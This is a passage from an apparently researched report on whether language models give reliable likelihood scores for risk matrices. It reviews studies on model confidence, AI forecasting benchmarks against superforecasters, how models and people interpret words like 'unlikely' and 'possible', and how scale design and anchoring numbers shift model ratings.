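This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions also have a cosine similarity near 0, and probes with very different weights can still make similar predictions. The researchers' intervention is more persuasive. Adding a multiple of the "confidence direction" to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B raised its average stated confidence on a set of maths problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. The problems were the same throughout, so stated confidence can change greatly without any change in the difficulty of the task.

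*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared confidence signals in one small model, Gemma 3 4B, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, but only 57.2% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.554, little better than guessing. The spread of its probabilities for the first word of the answer had an AUC of 0.701, and a probe on its last layer had an AUC of 0.805.

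Cacioli then tried to train the model to give better confidence estimates, using how often it had answered each training question correctly in ten attempts. The preregistered version failed, and the AUC fell to 0.509. A filter had removed the questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. A second version without the filter reached 0.774, but the model's stated confidence was then almost always 5% or 95%. Its answers were correct 22.3% of the time at 5% confidence and 77.1% of the time at 95%, and its overall accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. The second version was not in the original plan, and Cacioli treats it as exploratory.

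How the prompt asks for confidence may matter too. Miao and Ungar found that the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence (similarity up to +0.26), but opposed when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response (as low as −0.63). People filling in a matrix usually ask for the reasoning and the score together. However, the reasoning models in the LifeEval test also worked through the problem before stating their confidence and were the best calibrated, so Miao and Ungar's result for small models may not apply to large ones.

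Miao, Ungar and Cacioli tested only questions with known answers, so their results don't show whether models also have an internal estimate of how likely a future event is.

### How ForecastBench works

The best-known evidence on forecasts comes from ForecastBench, a continuous competition between AI systems that also includes forecasts by people. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the competition's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with people who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, known as superforecasters.

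Participants state probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have seen the outcomes in its training data. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens implies a probability of about 36%.

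The organisers put together each question set ten days before the forecasts are due and include the current market price in the prompt. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains that they score the market questions by taking the squared error of the forecast and subtracting the squared error of the market price on the due date. A score of 0 is as good as the market, and a negative score is better.

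The public leaderboard converts this into a Brier Index from 0 to 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a score of 50 as equivalent to always giving a 50% probability, and 100 as perfect foresight.

### Have the machines caught up?

In its July report, the Forecasting Research Institute found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In tests of equal accuracy with the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it.

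The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that the comparison uses a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It also noted that the results depend on which questions happen to resolve and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It concluded that the data fit parity better than they fit an AI lead, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

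Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objects to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It argues that AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed fixed at July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although teams forecast better than individuals. It also doubts that the market questions test judgment about new situations. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is close to looking up an answer in a sports database.

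The age of the baseline also makes the published scores hard to compare over time. Dominus notes that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, even though they made all their forecasts on a single day in 2024. Their index fell because the questions in the pool had become harder and the conversion to the index depends on the whole pool. Their score relative to the market stayed at −0.0173, compared with −0.0220 for Cassi's system. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved questions and has a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016, so the 0.0047 gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

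Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for lucky results among 527 tests. The test uses the market price on the due date, which is ten days more recent than the price in the prompt, so Dominus's main objection, that the entrants lost to the price they were shown, is slightly unfair to them. A second comparison does use the price in the prompt. Submitting that price unchanged would have earned an index of 70.93, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better.

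Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these p-values don't need the correction, because other people had named both entries before the analysis. That argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was doing well on much the same questions.

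The institute also runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Their typical index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Without the price, the models did barely better than if they had answered 50% every time, and with it they did worse than if they had copied it. A hospital estimating how likely its patient records are to go offline has no market price to put in the prompt.

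Good scores alone can't show whether a system makes its own forecasts or copies market prices. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. It also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's written reasoning for one meeting included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". However, the superforecasters on ForecastBench also had the market price, and some wrote that they had used it.

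### Tournaments with fresh human forecasts

Tournaments at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, largely avoid both problems. People and AI bots forecast the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the human forecasts from the bots. The platform chooses the human team, ten "Pros", for their track records. In spring 2026 they had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bot team was the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions.

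The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability), where both probabilities are those given to the actual outcome. A negative average means the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team averaged −20.03, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 it averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

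In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports an even smaller gap of −0.26 for the following season (p = 0.935), though four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus for the claim that its Pros led the models "by a large margin", which was true of the 2025 seasons but not of the 2026 results.

These results make near-parity much more credible than ForecastBench alone could, at least for the best systems on questions that resolve within months. They don't apply to AI systems in general. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

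### What made the forecasts good

The leading systems work through several steps instead of simply passing a question to a model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number.

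Looking up current information seems to matter most. In a review of its own tournaments and other research, Metaculus reports that one system, AIA Forecaster, had a Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test when its makers switched off search. The choice of search service appears to matter little. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran the same model with different search setups and found that none was clearly best.

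Aggregation means combining several forecasts, often by taking the median, so that errors in different directions partly cancel. In that tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more bots eventually worsened the result because they were less skilled.

Developers can also use past outcomes to correct a system. The simplest method, Platt scaling, fits a curve relating earlier forecasts to their outcomes and uses it to adjust new forecasts. Metaculus found that it lowered the Brier score of bots on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. A more ambitious method is to train the model itself on resolved questions. One such model, Foresight-32B, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions it had not trained on, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model that was only prompted. Some of the evidence for such training comes from tests on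 events that had already happened, where information about the outcome can leak in.

More effort per question also improves forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. In an earlier survey of bot makers, prizewinners made about 28 model calls per question and the others made 7. Among the winners, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. These survey results are only correlations, and in the spring 2026 survey none of the 33 features Metaculus tested was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

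A typical request to fill in a risk matrix includes almost none of this. The user pastes in a list of hazards and asks for a likelihood from 1 to 5 for each. The model produces all the scores in one response, often without searching for incident records. Nobody compares last year's scores with last year's incidents, so there is no data for fitting a correction. The question is usually vaguer as well. A risk register may just say "loss of network", whereas Metaculus gives its bots a deadline, detailed criteria for what counts as a yes, and a reminder that the status quo usually continues.

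An organisation could add most of these things by supplying the incident log, stating the period, running the prompt several times and keeping the scores for later checking. It should then test the resulting system, because the success of tournament bots does not show how well a bare prompt performs.

### Bare questions about 3,000 markets

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket whose outcomes were already known. The models received only the question, with no search, background or market price, and returned a probability for each.

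The researchers compared each model with a constant forecast equal to the overall share of questions that resolved yes. The results are for questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025.

| Model | Brier score | Constant forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.028 |
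| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.018 |

The Claude models reduced the error by 11% to 15%, a small improvement. Opus 4.6 was a slightly worse forecaster than the older Opus 4.1, although it had been one of the two best-calibrated models on the quiz questions of *Confidence Bench*.

A standard decomposition of the Brier score is reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability here means calibration error, not consistency between repeated ratings. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate questions with different outcome rates, and uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. For Opus on the later questions, the figures were 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. Its calibration was fairly good, and most of the error remained because its forecasts didn't do very well at separating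 the events that happened from those that didn't. In a risk matrix, such a model would put many hazards in the middle rows. Those ratings would have some justification but give little help in choosing among the hazards.

The Claude models also tended to make large errors on the same questions. The correlation between two models' squared errors on individual questions averaged 0.75 across all pairs. Asking a second Claude model to confirm a likelihood score therefore provides much less information than an independent second opinion would.

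Li and colleagues intended the later questions to have outcomes the models couldn't have seen. But their table lists training cutoffs after June 30, 2025 for three of the four Claude models, so those models may have seen some of the answers. The constant forecast has an advantage over the models because it uses the true share of yes outcomes, which nobody would know in advance. The researchers didn't compare the models with market prices or human forecasters, and they expect internet access would improve the scores.

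### Why this says little about rare hazards

Most of these tests use fairly common events. The less frequent outcome occurred in about a third of the Polymarket questions, judging from the constant forecast's score. In the spring Metaculus tournament, 33% of yes-or-no questions resolved yes. The hazards that matter most in a risk register may have a yearly probability of 1% or far less.

The Brier score is a poor guide to rare hazards because it depends on the absolute difference between the estimated and true probabilities, whereas the proportional error in expected loss depends on their ratio. If the true probability is p and the model's estimate is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is unavoidable, and for a hazard with a true probability of 1% it is 0.0099. An estimate of 5% adds 0.04² = 0.0016, which is a tiny difference on any leaderboard. But for a possible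 loss of £1 million, that estimate raises the calculated expected loss from £10,000 to £50,000.

The table compares this error with others. Its fourth column shows the expected penalty under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses.

| True probability | Stated probability | Added to expected Brier score | Expected log penalty (points) | Stated expected loss ÷ true expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
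| 50% | 54% | 0.0016 | 0.3 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.0016 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0016 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The Brier score penalizes an estimate of 5% for a 1% risk no more than an estimate of 54% for a 50% risk. Understating a small risk tenfold barely changes the score. The logarithmic score is better at detecting these errors, but only if the test contains enough rare events to affect the average.

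ForecastBench includes many unlikely events. Dominus found that half of its market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. These questions are less useful for testing estimates of small probabilities than they could be, because the prompt already contains the price and the scoring barely distinguishes 1% from 5%. The 95% interval for Cassi's score on market questions is 0.035 wide, about 22 times the penalty for confusing 1% with 5%.

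Some practices that improve tournament scores could make estimates of rare hazards less accurate. Metaculus reports that 38% of prizewinners in one season set a minimum and a maximum for their bots' forecasts, and that those who did so tended to score higher. These limits protect a bot from the huge penalty it would get if it misread a question and gave a probability of 0.1% to something that then happened. But a minimum of 3% would overstate the probability of a 1-in-1,000 hazard thirtyfold.

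If a model overstated every probability fivefold, the ranking by expected loss would still be right. Floors and rounding distort the ranking, because they inflate the rarest events most. Suppose one hazard has a 0.1% chance of costing £1 million and another has a 1% chance of costing £200,000. Their expected losses are £1,000 and £2,000. A model that says 5% for both makes them £50,000 and £10,000, so the smaller risk now looks five times as large as the other. (Accuracy on separate questions also doesn't guarantee that a model's answers to related ones are consistent.)

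An organisation can catch some of these errors by pooling its own records. Suppose a model gives 100 independent hazards a 5% chance each for the coming year. If that is right, the chance of seeing at most one event is 4%. If the true probability is 1% each, the chance is 74%. So a year with at most one event would be strong evidence that the scores were too high.

Checking stated probabilities against later events doesn't work for much rarer events. A register of 40 hazards provides 400 hazard-years of experience in a decade. If each hazard has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 96% chance that none occurs in that time. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the chance is still 67%. In both cases, the most likely ten-year record contains no events, even though the expected losses differ tenfold.

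## Experiments on what "unlikely" and "possible" mean to models and people

Many matrices label their likelihood rows with words instead of numbers. When a model rates a hazard "unlikely", the score depends on the probability the model attaches to that word, and its effect on the reader depends on how they understand the word. Researchers have measured how both models and people interpret such words.

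### How people read the words

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average numerical values that people gave to 52 expressions in 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. Adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" means about 10%.

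This is awkward for risk matrices, where each row may be five or ten times as likely as the one below. In the human readings compiled in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), "very unlikely" averages 11.6% and "remote" 7%. If a matrix uses "very unlikely" for a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, that probability is about a thousand times smaller than the average reader expects.

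"Possible" was an exception in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis because it meant different things to different people. Some take it to mean barely above zero and others about 50%, so the average may describe neither group well. People also agree less about negative words than about positive ones. In the experiment in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely".

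The severity of the harm also changes how people read a likelihood word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Speakers often soften bad news, and listeners seem to allow for this. Someone who reads a risk matrix this way counts severity twice, once in its own column and again in their estimate of the likelihood.

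### Eleven words and 19 models

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", stood for. One prompt asked only for a whole number from 0 to 100, and another also asked for a short explanation. Each model answered each prompt ten times for each expression. They compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages.

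The models put the words in the same order as people and gave almost the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Most of their other values were higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Values for this word also varied the most from model to model.

The upward shift is clear in the totals for opposite terms. People's averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85%, while the models' averages add up to about 96%. People's total falls below 100% because they place "likely" closer to 50% than they place "unlikely". Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found the same pattern in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*.

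Petridis and colleagues found only weak evidence that models inflate negative words more than positive ones, although their abstract singles out negative words without this caveat. The shift was significant for both kinds of word (p < 0.01). With the number-only prompt, it was on average 2.1 points larger for negative words (p = 0.05), but the median difference was only 0.9 points and a second test gave p = 0.067. With the explanation prompt, the difference wasn't significant. The paper calls the asymmetry suggestive. A two-point difference would rarely move a hazard to another row of a matrix with wide bands.

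Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it increased disagreement between models. It also caused strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano's answers for "impossible" were near zero in some runs, 50 in others and 90 in at least one, where it had reversed the scale. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text, and in one such run it gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%. Someone who read only the score column would miss these mistakes.

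### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested how closely models could recover a probability after putting it into words. They drew random whole numbers from 0 to 100 and asked each model for the word or short phrase that best described each number. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that word or phrase represented. If a model described 20 as "unlikely" and then converted "unlikely" to 15, the error was 5.

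A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25. A model that returns only k different numbers can't have an average error below 25/k. At best, each number covers a band 100/k wide, and a random point in a band is on average a quarter of the band's width from the middle.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
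| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than they would have by always answering 50, and Mistral 7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. The large models did well, but the test drew its numbers evenly from 0 to 100, so few were below 5 and the results provide little evidence about rare hazards.

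Filling in a risk matrix usually means choosing from a fixed list of labels. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this kind of choice by giving nine models 100 simulated estimates of an event's probability and having them pick one of seven labels, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same label for the same input. On average, the true probability was 8 points from the midpoint of the range that expert sources give for its chosen label. For most of the other models, which were mainly small, the average distance was between 24 and 41 points.

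Giving the models the most likely value instead of the 100 estimates didn't help, so the difficulty was in choosing the word rather than summarising the numbers. Unlike people, who show a severity effect, the models didn't consistently change their labels with the stakes, but the researchers compared only six settings, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations.

Petridis and colleagues argue that people will underestimate what a model means by "unlikely", because the model attaches a higher number to the word than they do. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the labels that models actually chose. All nine models they tested tended to pick words that were too strong for the probability, though GPT-5.4's bias was only about 1 point. The two studies used different human reference values and mostly different models. Neither supports a rule such as "add five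 points whenever a model says unlikely".

### When the model has its own belief

A risk register may include a sentence such as "the engineer thinks a pump failure is possible", which a model has to turn into a likelihood score. The score should reflect how likely the engineer thinks the failure is, but the model's own estimate may distort it.

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Each prompt described a speaker who believed that something was, for example, "likely" or "possible", and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. When the context gave no way to tell whether the statement was true, seven of the models matched the typical human reading better than individual people did.

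The researchers then used statements that were plainly true or false, such as facts about capital cities. The six best models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, even though the speakers used the same words. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. In a further set of 400 statements, all but one of the models also gave lower numbers for the false ones.

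Nobody seems to have published a replication with current models. Petridis and colleagues presented the words without any statement, so their results don't show whether the effect persists. An organisation could check by giving its model an engineer's sentence about a familiar hazard, then the same sentence about a hazard that sounds far-fetched.

### What a word is worth when a model uses it

A word's value can also come from results, i.e. from how often a model is right when it uses the word. Duan and colleagues asked models to answer questions with phrases such as "almost certain" or "I think" and checked the answers. They then gave each phrase a value between 0 and 1 and treated the average value of the phrases in an answer as its confidence, c. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their program chose the values that minimised the average of

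−z ln c − (1 − z) ln(1 − c).

If each answer contained only one phrase and nothing else affected the fit, the best value for a phrase would be the fraction of answers containing it that were correct. For example, a phrase that appeared in 20 answers, 7 of them correct, would get 0.35.

| Phrase | Average human reading | Value learned for GPT-4o on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
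| Confident | 90% | 84% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

The 0% for "likely" is hard to believe and may come from a handful of answers, since the training set had only 300 questions from each dataset. The method also pulls phrases with very similar spelling, such as "likely" and "unlikely", towards the same value, so that data on common phrases can help estimate rare ones.

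When used as confidence scores, the human values separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUC was 0.41, meaning that wrong answers tended to have slightly more confident wording than right ones. The learned values raised the AUC to only about 0.6.

The confidence level that a phrase signals on one task may not hold on another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured a model's internal confidence by how rarely its repeated answers contradicted one another, and averaged it for each phrase. For GPT-5, these averages predicted the confidence behind new sentences with a mean error of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence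 Estimation* (2025) also reports that phrases' confidence values, and even their ranking, change between datasets.

A table of values learned from quiz questions is therefore a poor way to convert the words in a risk register into numbers, especially since those values reflect confidence in answers, not the chance of events. Learning the right values for a register would require records of which hazards later happened.

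### One word in two rows

Suppose the boundary between likelihood levels 3 and 4 is 40%, and a model describes a hazard of severity 4 as "possible". The hazard is in level 4 and scores 16 if "possible" means 51%, the models' average reading, but it is in level 3 and scores 12 if the word means 37%, the human average. Northern Ireland's scheme rates 16 as "extreme" and 12 as "high".

This example depends on which human average one uses. Ulmer and colleagues report 42%, and Duan and colleagues list 46% in their table. The next table compares the 40% edge with the 50% edge that United Lincolnshire Hospitals use.

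| Average reading of "possible" | Edge at 40% | Edge at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Models, 51% | Upper row | Upper row |
| People, 37% | Lower row | Lower row |
| People, 42% | Upper row | Lower row |
| People, 46% | Upper row | Lower row |

If the boundary between two rows is at 50%, the models' average falls in a higher row than all three human averages. But it is only one point above the boundary, so many individual models could fall in the lower row. Differences between readers are probably a bigger problem. On many scales, someone who takes "possible" to mean 5% would put the hazard several rows lower than someone who takes it to mean about 50%, which is roughly the models' average.

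If the row is labelled "possible" and nobody converts the word to a number, everyone sees the same cell, and the disagreement about what "possible" means stays hidden until somebody has to decide how much to spend on the hazard.

### Printing numbers beside the words

One remedy is to print a numeric range next to each word. Wintle and colleagues tested this on 924 people, who read eight statements from US intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. One group saw the official range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click on a link to a table of ranges or hover over the word to see its range. A control group saw only the words.

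| Format | Best estimates inside the official range | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 59% | 32% |
| Linked table | 64% | 39% |
| Hover text | 65% | 40% |
| Range in brackets | 82% | 66% |

The overlap figures understate agreement, because the formula divides the shared part by the total span of both ranges. Someone who answers 10–15% when the official range is 5–20% scores only 33%, even though the answer is entirely inside that range. The first column avoids this problem and still shows a large benefit from brackets. The linked table helped little, partly because only 47% of the people who had it opened it. A key on another page of a risk policy would probably do no better.

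The order of the word and the number also matters. In an experiment described in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, "unlikely [20% chance]" drew people towards outcomes at the very end of the range, as "unlikely" alone did, but "20% chance [unlikely]" did not. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that ranges based on how readers already use the words worked better than those in the UN climate panel's reports. A row for yearly chances below 0.1% may therefore be clearer with only the number.

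These experiments tested human readers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues didn't include ranges in their prompts, so their results don't show whether ranges would have helped the weaker models. An organisation could test this by giving its model a list of known probabilities and asking for the matching rows, with and without the ranges in the prompt. Alternatively, it could ask the model for a number and have ordinary software assign the row. The register should show both the number and the label, so that readers don't have to guess what the label means.

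## Experiments that change the prompt but not the risk

A hazard's score should change only when the hazard does. Researchers can test this without knowing the true risk by changing something in the prompt that has no bearing on the hazard and measuring how far the score moves. If the same pump gets a likelihood of 2 under one prompt and 4 under another, at least one score is wrong.

Models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, so a fair test needs several runs of each version. If a score averages 2.4 over ten runs of one prompt and 2.6 over ten runs of another, while single runs range from 1 to 4, the difference could easily be chance. If all ten runs give 2 with one prompt and 3 with the other, the change in prompt almost certainly caused the difference.

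These experiments measure reliability, not validity, so they can expose a bad score but can't confirm a good one.

### A different scale

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) varied the rating scale. Five models rated 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity, using 16 scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Half the scales allowed only whole numbers and half allowed decimals. Half started at 0 or 1, and the other half had 0 in the middle and negative numbers below it.

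The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1, so that a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 both became 0.5. They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect. On average, switching between the scales in a pair changed a score by about 0.10 and moved about 20% of the texts to a different third of the range (low, middle or high).

A shift of 0.10 is 0.4 of a level on a five-level matrix axis, which matters for hazards near a boundary. In Northern Ireland's scheme, a hazard with severity 5 goes from a score of 10 ("high") to 15 ("extreme") if its likelihood rises from 2 to 3.

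Some of the shift is due to rounding. A three-point scale has only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, so a text that scores 0.3 on the decimal version must move by at least 0.2. If the decimal scores were evenly spread, rounding would move them by 0.125 on average, and the actual shift was 0.146. On the 21-point scale, however, rounding would account for only about 0.013 of a shift of 0.078. The three open models also ran at a setting that makes their answers vary, so some of the remaining shift might also appear between two runs on the same scale.

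None of the texts described hazards. Toxicity is probably the closest of the three to severity, because both run from none to extreme, whereas sentiment and political leaning run between two opposites. Toxicity ratings were also the most sensitive to the scale. Depending on what the researchers altered, 29% to 40% of the comments changed category, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 8% to 10% of the reviews.

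The worst results came from scales with negative numbers. The models put 12% to 22% of comments in the top third of decimal scales that started at 0 or 1, but 47% to 52% when 0 was in the middle, apparently because they treated 0 as "not toxic". Risk matrices rarely have negative levels, so this mistake is unlikely to matter for them. Organisations are more likely to change the number of levels, for example by copying ratings from a 10-point failure analysis into a five-level matrix. On whole-number scales, changing the number of points moved 21.5% of the texts to another category.

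Jo and colleagues tested whether longer instructions would make scores more stable. They used rubrics that listed what to look for, such as insults and threats in the toxicity task, and described weak and strong evidence of each. The rubrics made almost no difference to scale sensitivity (0.007 at most), but they didn't give a measurable threshold for each level. A severity table that puts any interruption of more than 8 hours at level 2 or above leaves less to interpretation, so it might work better. Running the open models with more reasoning reduced the average shift by no more than 0.016.

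Asking for extra columns can also change the estimates. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) included problems whose correct probability can be calculated from the prompt. For example, if 1% of cases have a fault, and a test detects 90% of faults but also gives a false alarm in 10% of sound cases, the chance of a fault after a positive test is 8.3%. In one experiment, models gave several candidate probabilities for each problem, either with or without a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Averaging the candidates with those weights, instead of equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so almost all of the increase came from the request changing the candidates themselves. A risk template that asks for a range and a confidence beside each likelihood could have a similar effect.

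### Irrelevant numbers

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic experiment, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. A common measure, the anchoring index, is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, which here is 20/55, or 0.36. The index is 0 if the anchor had no effect and 1 if the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

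*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether reasoning protects models from anchoring and five other biases. Seven models answered questions about management decisions on scales with 7 or 11 options. Each model answered each question ten times with the anchor and ten times without it. The anchor moved the answers towards itself by 16% of the scale on average, and by 11% to 20% in each model. On a five-level axis, 16% is about two thirds of a level.

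More reasoning didn't reduce the effect. Kraishan limited how much the models could reason and recorded how much they did, but most of them didn't follow the limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (word fragments) at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often went over their limit. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 responded roughly as intended, going from 0 to an average of 620 tokens, and its biases stayed about the same size. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but by an average of only 1.5% of the scale (p = 0.057). With just five questions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from reasoning, and it didn't test very long reasoning.

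Other evidence on this point conflicts. Jhang's literature review lists two studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models, and another in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt told them to ignore the number. Differences in study design could explain some of the conflict. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates the problem with 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, which vary the model, the system prompt, the distance of the anchor, how the prompt presented it, the question and the treatment of outliers. The paper argues that such choices can lead researchers to opposite conclusions.

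A model whose answers don't change with an anchor isn't necessarily well informed. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that anchors could leave models' answers unchanged when the models were confidently wrong and shift them when the models were accurate but unsure. A model should be unsure about the likelihoods of unfamiliar hazards, so anchors may affect those estimates more than answers about well-known facts.

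### Last year's score and the example row

Risk registers contain many numbers that could act as anchors. The most obvious is the previous score, which is in the prompt whenever someone pastes in last year's register and asks for an update.

In the closest experiment to this, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt added that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score". They drew that score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text.

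Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw this block. Grades fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of passing grades that Claude gave fell by 22 percentage points. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the added information reduced the effect in the setting where the researchers tried them.

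The number may not have caused all of this, since the prompt also implied that an earlier version had failed. In a few cases examined more closely, adding the block shifted the grades considerably, but changing the prior score within it made little further difference. This was clearest with GPT-4.1. The pattern fits a general lowering of grades better than a pull towards a particular value. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would have raised the grades.

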